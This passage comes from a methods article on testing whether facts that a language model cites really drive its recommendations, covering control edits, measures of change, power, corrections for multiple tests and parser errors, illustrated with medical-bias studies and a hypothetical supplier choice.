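Yang and colleagues also reran a published test with this comparison added. The MedPerturb paper, which introduced a set of edited medical cases, had reported that a patient's gender and writing style influenced models' treatment advice more than doctors' advice. The set has 100 cases, some from computer-written summaries of cancer patients and some from health questions on Reddit. For each case, a model answers yes or no to whether the patient can manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needs resources such as lab tests. The edits swap the patient's gender, remove it, add hesitant phrases such as "I think", or add exclamation marks and colourful words such as "really".

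Four edits, three questions, two Llama models and five measures of change gave 120 comparisons between an edit and a matched paraphrase. Only 5 were statistically significant, and all 5 involved colourful language and the smaller model. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question.

In a separate check, the researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt and looked for edits that changed the answers more than resampling the same prompt would. The edit did so in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. This check alone would have suggested 14 effects, but 12 of them were indistinguishable from the effect of a paraphrase. Some of the drop from 14 to 2 may be statistical, because the comparison with resampling used only sampled answers, while two of the five measures in the comparison with paraphrases used the model's underlying probabilities. The comparison with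 paraphrases was also a more demanding test. Yang and colleagues do not estimate how much each difference contributed.

The same check shows why passing a noise test is weak evidence. The gender swap moved both models' answers to the question about managing at home by almost the same amount. The change counted as significant only for the larger model, because that model's answers varied less than half as much from run to run.

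Another reanalysis, of Q-Pain, a dataset on pain treatment, is less convincing. With GPT-2 Large, an early and very small model, the likelihood of denying treatment differed significantly in 5 of 28 comparisons between demographic groups. In 4 of those 5, a paraphrase also had a significant effect. Two significant effects can differ in size, though, so this doesn't show whether race added anything. Comparing the effects directly is more informative. Changing a white patient to an Asian one shifted the model's answers significantly relative to adding an irrelevant sentence, but hardly at all relative to a paraphrase of matching size.

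These results don't show that the models ignore gender or race, because a test with 50 or 100 cases can easily miss a small effect. Yang and colleagues interpret their negative results only as a failure to distinguish the edit's effect from that of a paraphrase.

### Six controls

A paraphrase is one of several possible controls. The table lists six, ordered roughly from the least work to the most, for a version of the supplier file that also includes a third firm, C.

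| Control | Supplier example | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged rerun | Submit the original file again | Chance, and variation in the computing service |
| Irrelevant sentence | Add "B repainted its offices last year" to B's profile | An effect of extra text |
| Matched paraphrase | Reword as much of B's profile as the fact edit changed | An effect of new wording |
| Same edit elsewhere | Put the new sentence in C's profile | An effect of where the edit falls |
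| Positive control | State that A has lost its licence to carry medicines | A test too weak to find anything |
| Negative control | Change B's street number | A test that finds effects everywhere |

### Running the same prompt again

Even greedy decoding does not guarantee the same answer twice. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how many people are using the service, and batch size can slightly alter the results (Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison 2025). Providers also change their systems without telling anyone, according to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025). If the tester runs the original prompt in March and the edited one in April, a change in between could look like an effect of editing the fact. Alternating the two prompts within one session avoids this.

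Young and Matthews (2026) measured this kind of noise in *EQUITRIAGE*, a study of emergency care. Five models read short descriptions of patients and rated their urgency from 1 to 5. When the researchers changed each patient's gender and first name, Gemini-3-Flash changed 11.7% of its ratings. To see how many ratings would change anyway, they submitted 500 descriptions to the model twice, without changing them, at temperature 0. Of the 499 usable pairs, 2 had different ratings (0.4%, 95% confidence interval 0.05% to 1.4%). Noise of that size can't explain the 11.7%, although the rerun used a different online service from the main test, so the noise in the main test may have been somewhat different.

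The researchers reran only Gemini, but their study contains what looks like an accidental rerun of the other four models. In one condition they removed the name, age and gender from both descriptions in each pair and replaced "he" and "she" with "they". Since the descriptions had differed only in name and gender, they should now have been identical, and any difference between the ratings should have been noise. Gemini's ratings differed in 0.5% of pairs, in line with the rerun. The other models were much less steady:

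| Model | Ratings changed, name and gender swapped | Ratings changed, name, age and gender removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews treat these figures as mixed results for a method of reducing bias. The figures also serve as a noise check, and they suggest that three of the five models would have changed about as many ratings, or more, if the patient's gender had stayed the same. A few gendered words may have remained in the medical histories, but they could hardly explain a figure as high as 63.5%. DeepSeek probably did respond to gender, though the share of ratings that changed is too crude a measure to show it. When gender was visible and DeepSeek's rating changed, the female patient got the less urgent rating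 2.15 times as often as the male patient. That ratio fell to 1.00 when gender was removed.

A tester needs to measure noise for each model by rerunning the unchanged prompt on the service that will run the real test. Close decisions need the most reruns. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that variation between runs is negligible when a token's probability is near 0 or 1 and significant when it lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Ordinary sampling noise is also larger for close decisions. If a model picks A with probability 0.6, the difference in A's share between two batches of 30 runs has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, so gaps of 10 points will be common even when the prompts are identical. At a probability of 0.98, the standard deviation is under 4 points.

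Reruns don't measure how a model reacts to harmless changes in the text, and those reactions can be larger than the differences between reruns. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the share of distinct outputs from GPT-4o mini at temperature 0 was about 0.24 for exact repeats and 0.57 when the input varied. That share counts any difference in wording, so a rephrased answer is distinct even if it still recommends A. Young and Matthews's test is more relevant. When they replaced patients' names with others of the same gender and race, such as "Aaliyah" for "Keisha", Gemini changed 18.5% of its ratings. When they changed only the gender, it changed 19.2%. Both tests used the same service as the rerun, but the number of outputs suggests that the researchers compared them with original ratings from the other service, which may have inflated both figures. Any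 inflation was presumably about equal, though, and DeepSeek, which stayed on one service throughout, had a similarly small gap (9.9% for names and 11.0% for gender).

### Adding or rewording text

The simplest control for an edit that adds text is to add an irrelevant sentence instead. In the MedPerturb cases, Yang and colleagues added "A family member came with me to the appointment." The sentence should suit the document without bearing on the decision, which can be hard to ensure. For example, "B opened a new depot last year" may be relevant because a new depot could make deliveries more reliable.

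The control sentence's length matters up to a point. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) put between 1 and 300 tokens of irrelevant text in front of a question. The text made the right answer less likely, but the effect levelled off at about 50 tokens. The one-sentence edits in a typical fact test are short enough for length to matter, so a five-word control is a poor match for a forty-word edit.

A control edit should match the original edit in topic as well as length, because irrelevant texts differ in how much they distract. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested models on finding one record among 300. Even with the number and length of the records held constant, accuracy depended on how easily a model could confuse the wrong records with the right one. Similarly, the reasoning models in *Lost in the Noise* (2026) became less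 accurate as irrelevant material grew more similar to the question. A sentence about office paint may therefore distract too little to be a fair control for an edit about refrigeration. A sentence about the temperature of B's staff canteen would be closer in topic and still shouldn't affect the choice.

When an edit replaces words without adding any, a paraphrase is a closer match. Yang and colleagues first calculate the share of tokens that the fact edit changes. They then have a model paraphrase the original prompt up to 50 times, until the share of tokens changed is within half a percentage point of the fact edit's share. If no paraphrase is close enough, they generally take the nearest one that doesn't exceed the target. In a 58-token message from a patient whose arms hurt after sneezing, the gender swap changed one token, so the paraphrase also changed one, turning a "somewhat intense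 ache" into a "fairly intense ache".

Matching the size of the edits matters because larger paraphrases change more answers. When the researchers raised the share of reworded tokens from 5% to 60%, the smaller Llama model's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on managing at home and from 5% to 13% on visiting a clinic. A tester could therefore miss a real effect by comparing a three-word fact edit with a rewrite of the whole page, or find an effect that isn't there by comparing a long edit with a three-word paraphrase. The second error appears with both style edits in MedPerturb, hesitant and colourful language, which seemed to have strong effects when compared with the short added sentence about a family member. Compared with matched paraphrases, hesitant language had no significant effect, and colourful language's effect on the smaller model's flip rate for managing at home fell from 26 points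 to 17.

Even those 17 points may slightly overstate the effect. The typical colourful edit changed more than half the tokens in a case, and some edits added several times the original text. The paraphrasing model often failed to match changes that large. When the target was a change of more than 20%, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within the tolerance, and the rest changed too little. Most of the shortfalls for colourful language were small, so Yang and colleagues doubt that they explain the effect. The gender edits were short, and 98% of their paraphrases were within tolerance. Most fact edits are also short, so paraphrases should match them well in the test described here.

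### Edits with known answers

The test itself still needs checking. A test that always finds an effect, or never does, cannot distinguish the facts that drive the recommendation from those that don't.

Yang and colleagues checked for both faults. As a positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The swap changed the answer in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one, which was 84 and 96 percentage points more often than the matched paraphrase did. As a negative control, they asked the same question after adding one year to the patient's age. On the smaller model, the effect was not significant on four of the five measures and barely significant on the fifth (p = 0.046).

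An edit that reverses the literal answer to a question is about as strong as an edit can be, so detecting it does not prove that the test would detect a 10-point shift in a recommendation. A better positive control is a moderate effect that the tester has good reason to expect. Yang and colleagues provide an example using biographies of professors and nurses. When they changed a biography from male to female, two Qwen models became less inclined to call its subject a professor, and this shift was clearly distinguishable from the effects of paraphrasing the biography or adding a sentence. It changed very few of the final answers, so the method can detect small but real effects. The buyer could similarly raise B's price by half and check that the model becomes more inclined to recommend A.

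### Rastogi's five conditions

Rastogi's study of rejected candidates combines several of these controls in a single design. In the film question described earlier, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complained that a rejected film's profile did not mention the director's death, Rastogi asked again under five conditions:

- The prompt stays the same.
- The rejected film's profile gains the missing fact, in a sentence that gives 2010 as the year of the director's death.
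- The rejected film's profile gains an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.
- The missing fact goes to a film that the model did not mention, *The Subterraneans*.
- The irrelevant sentence goes to *The Subterraneans*.

Only the second condition changed the model's choice, and the model cited the inserted sentence as its reason. When the irrelevant sentence was inserted instead, the model again listed the missing death as a problem.

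Each of the four edits puts one of two sentences in one of two profiles. Both sentences go in the same place within a profile, so comparing their results there shows the effect of content. To measure the effect of location, the same sentence is compared across the two profiles. The unmentioned option also lacks the missing fact, so if the model applies the criterion it stated, supplying the fact should help that option too.

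Rastogi ran the design in three parts. Part A tested three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) on questions with four options. Part B tested three different models on questions with four options, and Part C tested the Part A models on questions with six. In each cell below, the first number is how many times the model switched to the edited option under the first edit but not the second, and the other number is the reverse. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correcting for twelve comparisons.

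| Comparison | Part A | Part B | Part C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named fact or irrelevant sentence, at the rejected option | 25 to 7* | 10 to 6 | 32 to 15 |
| Named fact or irrelevant sentence, at the unmentioned option | 17 to 6 | 13 to 4 | 22 to 5* |
| Irrelevant sentence at the rejected or the unmentioned option | 19 to 9 | 11 to 9 | 36 to 9* |

The 25 to 7 result in Part A is the best evidence that the stated reasons mattered. It holds when any one of the three models is removed, and noise cannot explain it, because greedy decoding reproduced the original choice in every unedited rerun. The effect is still small, at a net 18 items out of about 380. Supplying the fact the model had complained about changed the outcome just under 5 percentage points more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did.

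The rest of the study only partly supports this result. Part B did not replicate it, possibly because it had fewer items. Part B's models were also all from the Qwen family or built on a Qwen model, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of model. In Part C, the difference at the rejected option was no longer significant after correction. Rastogi had designed the study to make the comparison at the unmentioned option. That difference was not significant in Part A (corrected p = 0.24), and it was significant in Part C only because of Mistral-7B. However, all six comparisons of content lean the same way, which would be surprising if content had no effect.

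The strongest result, from Part C, doesn't depend on what the sentence said. The same irrelevant sentence drew the model to the rejected option but not to the unmentioned one in 36 items, and the reverse happened in only 9. This holds whichever model Rastogi leaves out. It may be because the option a model names as rejected is usually its second choice, so it takes less to put that option first. The rejected options did start with about twice the probability of the unmentioned ones. To test this explanation, Rastogi looked at 87 items in which the two options had started fairly close together. The sentence drew the model to only the rejected option in 8 of them and to only the unmentioned one in 1. But nearly all of the 87 items came from Llama, and nine cases are too few to show whether the explanation is right.

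The result in *The Intrusion Pathway* doesn't necessarily contradict this. Its irrelevant text did about the same damage before the question, after it or in the middle, but those positions differ only in their distance from the question. Moving a sentence from B's profile to C's changes which supplier the sentence is about, and that may be what matters.

The location of the harmless edit matters to the buyer because a model is most likely to cite facts about the strongest alternative, and any edit to that alternative's profile may be unusually likely to change the recommendation. If the buyer cleared B's temperature record and compared the result with an unedited file, the effect of editing the profile at all would be counted as part of the failure's influence. The harmless edit therefore belongs in the same profile as the fact edit, preferably in the same line.

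### What an imperfect match leaves open

Comparing two sentences in one profile still doesn't settle whether the named fact caused the switches, because Rastogi's sentences also differed in other ways. The sentence with the missing fact came from the same question, but the irrelevant one almost always came from elsewhere in the dataset, with its subject replaced, and could be absurd. In the film example, it described the rejected film as the 39th season of a Chilean football league. A model might ignore that sentence because it is nonsense rather than because it omits the director's death.

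Rastogi measured the problem by how predictable each sentence was to the models. The two kinds of sentence differed by about 1.2 nats per token, so the average token was roughly three times as probable in one kind as in the other. The irrelevant sentences were presumably the less predictable ones. In the third of Part A items where the two kinds were closest, switches at the rejected option still favoured the named fact twice as often as the reverse. But the result was no longer significant (p = 0.10), partly because there were fewer items.

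Accounting for two other differences between the sentences changed the effect in opposite directions. The sentence with the named fact mentioned another candidate in 28% of cases, compared with 4% for the irrelevant one. Among items where neither sentence did so, the effect grew to 19 items against 4. The irrelevant sentences were much more likely to state who someone's parents were, and among items where the two sentences matched on that, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Rastogi concludes that the study bounds an effect but does not establish one, at least until an experiment matches the sentences for fluency from the start.

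A buyer who writes a single pair of sentences by hand can avoid most of this. For example, "B had no temperature failures last year" and "B had no changes of address last year" have the same structure and length, sound equally natural and name no other supplier.

### When a paraphrase changes the meaning

A matched paraphrase can fail in the opposite way, by changing the meaning. The control then has a real effect of its own, and the fact edit has to exceed that as well. "Fairly intense" is arguably a little stronger than "somewhat intense", and a doctor might care about the difference. If the MedQA paraphrases changed the meaning in this way, the gender swap may have mattered after all, and the comparison hid its effect.

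Yang and colleagues accept that a paraphrase can change the meaning, particularly in medical text, where small changes in wording can alter the emphasis or make a patient seem less reliable. They argue that such paraphrases make the test stricter, so an effect that passes is more credible. They give this as a further reason not to treat a failure as proof that the fact had no influence.

That answer is sound for confirming that a cited fact had an influence. It is less helpful for showing that a fact had no effect, because a clumsy enough paraphrase could make any fact seem irrelevant. Adding a sentence is a useful second control because it leaves the original wording unchanged. The gender edits in MedPerturb did not have a significantly larger effect than an added sentence either, so overly strong paraphrases probably don't explain those results. They are a bigger concern for hesitant and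 colourful language, where the paraphrase had to rewrite half the case or more.

Using several harmless edits also makes the test depend less on any one of them. Yang and colleagues suggest, as future work, testing an edit against a distribution of acceptable small rewordings. The buyer could write 19 harmless edits to B's profile, have someone else confirm that none of them should matter, and run each as many times as the fact edit. If clearing the temperature record affected the model no differently from the harmless edits, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of causing the largest fall in A's share. At 30 runs per prompt, the 20 edits take 600 runs, which is a lot for one purchase but reasonable if the same model will vet hundreds of suppliers.

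## Measuring how far the recommendation moved

Once the buyer has answers to the original prompt, the fact edit and a matched control, they can measure how much the answers differ. Counting only changed recommendations can miss an edit's effect, because an edit can make a recommendation much less certain without changing it. The number and kind of runs also matter, because a large change over many runs of one supplier file may not carry over to another.

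### Four measures of change

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the recommendation differs after an edit. For N cases, with xᵢ as the original prompt in case i and xᵢ′ as the edited one,

Flip rate = (number of cases in which M(xᵢ′) ≠ M(xᵢ)) / N

The flip rate doesn't measure direction. If an edit moves ten files from A to B and ten others from B to A, it produces twenty flips but leaves A's overall share unchanged. Flips also happen by chance. If the model picks A with probability 0.9 on both prompts and the tester runs each prompt once, the two answers will differ 18% of the time.

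Influence, defined earlier as the change in the probability of the recommendation, shows whether that probability rose or fell, but it tracks only one option. In a file with three suppliers where the model recommends A, an edit could leave A at 60% while B falls from 30% to 10% and C rises from 10% to 30%. The influence would then be zero, even though the probabilities of B and C changed.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares all the options at once. Let P be their probabilities before the edit, Q their probabilities after it, and R the average of the two. Then

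JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖R) + ½ KL(Q‖R)

KL(P‖R) = Σ P(k) log₂[P(k) / R(k)], summed over the options k

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. If P is the distribution of recommendations before the edit and Q is the distribution after it, KL(P‖Q) becomes infinite when an option disappears after the edit. This happens easily when the probabilities are shares of a few dozen runs. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite and, with base-2 logarithms, ranges from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no option in common.

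Suppose an edit lowers A's probability from 0.95 to 0.85 and raises B's from 0.05 to 0.15. The averages are 0.90 and 0.10, so

KL(P‖R) = 0.95 log₂(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.024

KL(Q‖R) = 0.85 log₂(0.85/0.90) + 0.15 log₂(0.15/0.10) ≈ 0.018

and the divergence is about 0.021 bits. B's chances have tripled, but greedy decoding picks A both times, so this shift never counts as a flip.

Divergence has no sign, so it can't show whether an edit helped A or hurt it. Signed regression can, provided that the tester has many cases and can make the edit in both directions. In some files, B has a temperature failure for the tester to remove, and in others B has a clean record to which the tester adds one. Set dᵢ to +1 where the edit adds a failure and −1 where it removes one. Let Δᵢ be A's log-odds after the fact edit minus its log-odds after the matched control, where the log-odds of a probability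 p are ln[p / (1 − p)]. The model is

Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ

and the estimate of β is simply the average of dᵢΔᵢ. A positive β means that a failure on B's record tends to favour A. Random changes, which go either way, tend to cancel out.

The measures can rank the same two changes differently:

| Measure | A falls from 0.95 to 0.85 | A falls from 0.55 to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Flip under greedy decoding | No | Yes |
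| Change in probability | −10 points | −10 points |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.021 bits | 0.007 bits |
| Change in log-odds | −1.21 | −0.40 |

### What each measure can detect

In *Compared to What?*, Yang and colleagues ran simulations to find out which measures pick up a real effect. They took the Llama models' actual log-odds on the MedPerturb medical cases and added random noise to imitate a harmless edit, or the same amount of noise plus an extra random shift to imitate a fact edit. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of noise and shift. On the question about visiting a clinic, divergence detected moderate shifts for the smaller model almost every time, while the flip rate barely exceeded the test's 5% false-alarm rate. On a question that the model answered "yes" in 99 of 100 cases, divergence stayed sensitive, but two other measures based on final answers never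 detected anything.

The comparison puts the flip rate at somewhat of a disadvantage because the simulation calculated divergence from exact probabilities but the flip rate from a single sampled answer per prompt. Part of the gap is therefore sampling noise, which more runs would reduce. The simulated shifts had no consistent direction, so the results don't cover signed regression.

In the earlier test on biographies of professors and nurses, Yang and colleagues estimated from 4,472 gender-swapped biographies that changing one to female lowered the larger Qwen model's log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. Yet the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a matched paraphrase did. The log-odds had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20, so for most biographies a shift of half a unit was far too small to change the answer. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the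 excess flips for the 8-billion-parameter model were no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09), while divergence and regression still detected the effect easily.

Someone auditing a model for bias would want to know about such a lean, because it might decide closer cases than these. But a buyer who reads that a fact was decisive expects the recommendation to depend on it. A half-unit shift would lower the probability of A from 90% to about 85%, which is detectable with enough runs but hardly decisive. The change in probability therefore suits the buyer best. Divergence and regression are more useful for finding weak influences across many cases.

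### When the provider gives no probabilities

Some providers don't reveal a model's probabilities (Yang and colleagues give Claude as an example). A tester can still estimate them by running each prompt many times and counting the answers. Miller (2024) also recommends this method in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* when a model reasons before answering.

Lowering the temperature makes the answers vary less, but it also changes the quantity being measured. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one across true-or-false questions. Its average score is two thirds at temperature 1. At temperature 0 the score rises to three quarters, because the model always gives its more likely answer, which is correct on three quarters of the questions. The buyer should test at the temperature that the real recommendations will use.

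Pawar and colleagues used only the answers when they tested Claude, GPT and Gemini models. They submitted each edited input three times at temperature 0 and excluded invalid responses. With three valid responses, a fact's necessity score in one case can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and at temperature 0 the second and third responses will often repeat the first. Their averages over 100 cases are much more informative than any individual score. Excluding invalid responses can also hide a change in the model's behaviour, for example if it declines to choose in 10 of 40 runs once B's failure is removed.

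A tester can also calculate divergence from counted answers, but random variation pushes the average above zero even when the underlying probabilities haven't changed. Two batches of ten runs of the same prompt, with A's probability at 0.95 throughout, differ by about 0.03 bits on average, more than the real shift in the calculation above. In the resampling check described earlier, Yang and colleagues used a permutation test to account for this. They pooled the 20 answers to the two versions of each medical case, shuffled them into two groups of ten and recalculated the divergence. They did this 10,000 times to find how large an average divergence chance alone would produce. Cases in which all 20 answers agreed contributed nothing, and only 7 to 80 of the 100 cases had any disagreement, depending on the question, edit and model.

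### The supplier test with 40 runs

Suppose the buyer runs four versions of the vaccine file 40 times each. Both fact edits change about as many words as the paraphrase, and all three edits are in B's profile.

| Version of the file | Runs recommending A | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 of 40 | 90% |
| Matched paraphrase | 33 of 40 | 82.5% |
| B's temperature failure removed | 14 of 40 | 35% |
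| B's punctuality raised to match A's | 34 of 40 | 85% |

Removing the failure lowers A's share by 55 points from the original and by 47.5 points from the paraphrase. The smaller figure is the failure's influence beyond the control. Its standard error, which measures the uncertainty from a limited number of runs, is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂] = √[0.825 × 0.175/40 + 0.35 × 0.65/40] ≈ 0.096

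and the 95% interval is 0.475 ± 1.96 × 0.096, or about 29 to 66 points. The failure clearly influenced the recommendation. The buyer's written prediction was a fall of at least 30 points, and the data don't quite exclude a slightly smaller one.

The result for punctuality is harder to interpret. A's share is 2.5 points higher than after the paraphrase, so there is no sign that punctuality helped A. But the 95% interval runs from a 19-point rise to a 14-point drop. A 14-point drop would be a meaningful influence if the model had cited punctuality as a reason, and this test could easily have missed it. The test found no effect, but the buyer can't yet call punctuality idle.

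Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that anyone who reports no change should also report how large a change the test could have missed. The tester can also set a limit beforehand, below which an effect is too small to matter. If that limit is 10 points, punctuality counts as idle only when the whole interval for its effect lies within 10 points of zero.

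These intervals assume that the error in each share follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on this assumption and reports that the bootstrap, a common alternative that repeatedly resamples the data, also gives poor intervals. If all 40 runs recommended A, for example, the bell-curve formula would give a standard error of zero, as if the model could never choose B. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, runs from 91% to 100% in that case. In the supplier test, combining the Wilson intervals for the two shares gives 26 to 63 points for the failure and still allows a 14-point drop for punctuality, so the conclusions stay the same.

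### How many runs are enough

The buyer can estimate the necessary number of runs in advance. Power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, each version of the prompt needs roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. To tell 90% from 80%, this is 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 runs per version. With only 40, the chance of detecting the difference is about one in four. To tell 90% from 85%, the buyer needs about 680 runs per version, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the denominator's effect on the total.

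A drop from 82.5% to 35%, like the one in the supplier test, takes only 13 runs to detect. Confirming that a fact was decisive therefore takes far fewer runs than showing that one had no effect. A buyer with a limited budget could run every fact edit 40 times and save the larger batches for facts that seem to have no effect. The buyer would need to set the number of runs beforehand, because adding runs until a result becomes significant makes false alarms more likely.

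### One file or many

The 40 runs show how the model treats one supplier file. To learn whether it generally counts temperature failures against vaccine carriers, the buyer needs to test a sample of files rather than run the same one more times.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between runs of one question prediction noise and the variation between questions data noise. For a fact test with N files and K runs of each version, the variance of the average effect is

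(variance of the true effect between files + average run-to-run variance / K) / N

Increasing K reduces only the uncertainty from run-to-run variation. Suppose the buyer has ten files, and removing the failure switches every run from A to B in five of them and changes nothing in the other five. The average effect is 50 points. If the buyer runs each version of each file 40 times and treats the 400 runs per version as independent, the margin of error appears to be about 5 points. Calculated from the ten files, it is about 33 points. Different wordings of the same case aren't independent either. Kaplan asked most questions in six wordings and treated each question, rather than each wording, as the independent unit.

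Extra runs are still useful when the model varies a lot from run to run. Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, using tests with right and wrong answers, and found that prediction noise usually exceeded data noise. It is unknown whether this holds for recommendations.

Wang also shows that comparing answers question by question lets a tester detect smaller differences. On a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing the answers this way reduced that threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduced it to between 2 and 4. A fact test can use the same pairing because each file has a fact-edited version and a control version.

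When the model gives one answer per version, the standard paired test is McNemar's. It compares the number of files in which only the fact edit changed the recommendation with the number in which only the control edit did, and ignores the rest. If the fact has no effect beyond the control's, each file counted is equally likely to be in either group.

Suppose the fact edit changes the recommendation in 20 of 100 files and the control changes it in 12, including 10 files where both do. That leaves 10 files that only the fact edit changed and 2 that only the control changed. If each of these 12 files were equally likely to fall in either group, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.04. A test that ignored the pairing would compare 20% with 12% and get a p-value of about 0.12. When only a few files changed under one edit but not the other, the calculation can use exact coin-toss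 probabilities. Chandrahas (2026) does this in *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models, when there are fewer than 25 such files.

McNemar's test doesn't apply to the 40 runs of the vaccine file, since run 7 of the original isn't paired with run 7 of the edited version. The test also needs one answer per version of each file. With several runs per file, the tester can average them within each file and compare the averages. To test flip rates, Yang and colleagues resampled whole cases, keeping each case's fact edit and paraphrase together.

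### Testing several facts at once

A buyer who tests every fact in a file will probably find an effect somewhere by chance. If a client profile has 18 details, none of which affects the recommendation, and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 60%, assuming the tests are independent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 18 details, each would need a p-value below about 0.003. Holm's method gives the same protection but is less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first corrected value above 0.05.

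Rastogi applied Holm's method to twelve comparisons in the study of rejected candidates, and four remained significant. The 25 to 7 result for supplying the named fact had a raw p-value of about 0.002. This was the third smallest of the twelve, so it was multiplied by 10, giving a corrected value of 0.021. The equivalent result with six options, 32 to 15, had a raw p-value of about 0.019, which would have been significant on its own, but its corrected value was 0.149.

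The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results instead of trying to prevent every one. It may suit a first search through a long file for facts worth testing again. Chandrahas argues that either correction should count every comparison the tester made, including those left out of the write-up.

### Reading the wrong answer

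All these calculations assume that the tester has recorded each recommendation correctly. With thousands of responses, a program called a parser usually has to extract the choice from the text, and it can make mistakes without producing an error message.

In 17.1% of the responses clear enough to check, Rastogi's first parser returned an option that the model had rejected. In the film example, the model answered one edited prompt by choosing option E, *Nootrukku Nooru*, and then explained why it ruled out option A, but the parser recorded A. With the uncorrected parser, six comparisons would have survived instead of four. The parser also recognised only four of the six option letters in one test, and it sometimes missed a title when the model left off the part in parentheses. After the corrections, it agreed with an independent rule on all 10,038 responses compared.

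Errors of this kind can hide an effect or create one. If a parser swapped A and B in 17.1% of the buyer's responses to both the paraphrase and the fact edit, the 47.5-point effect would appear as about 31 points. But the errors may be more common after one edit than the other. An edit to B's profile could lead the model to explain at greater length why it still rejects B, and a parser that picks up the last supplier named would record those explanations as switches to B.

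The simplest precaution is to ask for the choice on a separate line in a fixed format, in every version of the prompt. The tester should also read a sample of responses from each version, without knowing which version produced them, and compare the choices they find with the parser's output. They should count unreadable responses separately for each version.

### When the text and the probabilities disagree

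Reading the model's probabilities avoids the parser but can give a different answer from the written reply. The usual method compares the probabilities of the option letters at the first token of the reply. But a chat model might start with "Based on", in which case the probabilities of "A" and "B" at that position describe replies it would rarely write. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresented chat models' written answers, especially on sensitive questions where a refusal was likely, and were more sensitive to the prompt's format than the written answers were. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers generally scored better than first-token readings on a multiple-choice exam.

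Rastogi recorded both the model's written choice and the probability it gave the edited option when forced to answer with a single letter. In the film example, the missing death date switched the written choice but raised the rejected film's probability only from 0.055 to 0.079. The irrelevant sentence, which had not switched the choice, raised it more, to 0.089.

Across the study, the two readings agreed on the direction of all six comparisons between the named fact and an irrelevant sentence, but disagreed on four of the six comparisons between locations. One of those four was the study's strongest result, the pull of an irrelevant sentence towards the rejected option. By the probability reading, the sentence helped the unmentioned option slightly more than the rejected one. Rastogi tested three explanations, including that the rejected option started with a higher probability and so had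 less room to rise, and found support for none.

The readings also covered different responses. The probability reading worked on every response from four of the six models, but on another model it worked on only 55% of responses with four options and 33% with six. It never worked on the sixth, a reasoning model that always began with its reasoning instead of a letter. Small changes in how Rastogi asked for the letter also affected the probability. On one model, moving the instruction out of a separate user message changed the recorded probability by a factor of about ten in over a third of the responses.

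Switching off a model's reasoning to get a letter straight away can also change the measurement. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and measured how far its behaviour shifted. With reasoning on, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful, whereas with reasoning off they shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. Kaplan changed the model and not the prompt, so the result doesn't show how reasoning alters the effect of a fact edit.

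When a buyer will act on the written recommendation, the main outcome should be the model's written choice, tested with the same reasoning setting the buyer will use. Probabilities are a useful second measure if they agree with the written choices on the unedited prompts. If the two measures then disagree about the effect of an edit, the tester should report both and base any claim about the recommendation on the written choice.

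## When several facts support the same recommendation

In the 40-run test, A's share fell sharply when the buyer removed B's temperature failure. If A's share had stayed the same, the buyer could not have concluded that the failure had no influence on the recommendation, because another fact in the file might have been enough to rule B out.

Imagine that B's licence to carry medicines has also expired. The buyer runs four versions of this new file 40 times each, with these (invented) results:

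| Version of the file | Runs recommending A |
|---|---|
| Both defects present | 40 of 40 |
| Temperature failure removed | 39 of 40 |
| Licence renewed | 39 of 40 |
| Failure removed and licence renewed | 6 of 40 |

Removing either defect alone changes A's share by only 2.5 points, which is well within chance, so a buyer who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither affects the recommendation. But removing both lowers A's share by 85 points. Once the licence is valid, removing the failure takes A from 39 runs to 6, a drop of 82.5 points with a 95% interval of roughly 70 to 95. Either defect is enough to produce the recommendation, so it is overdetermined.

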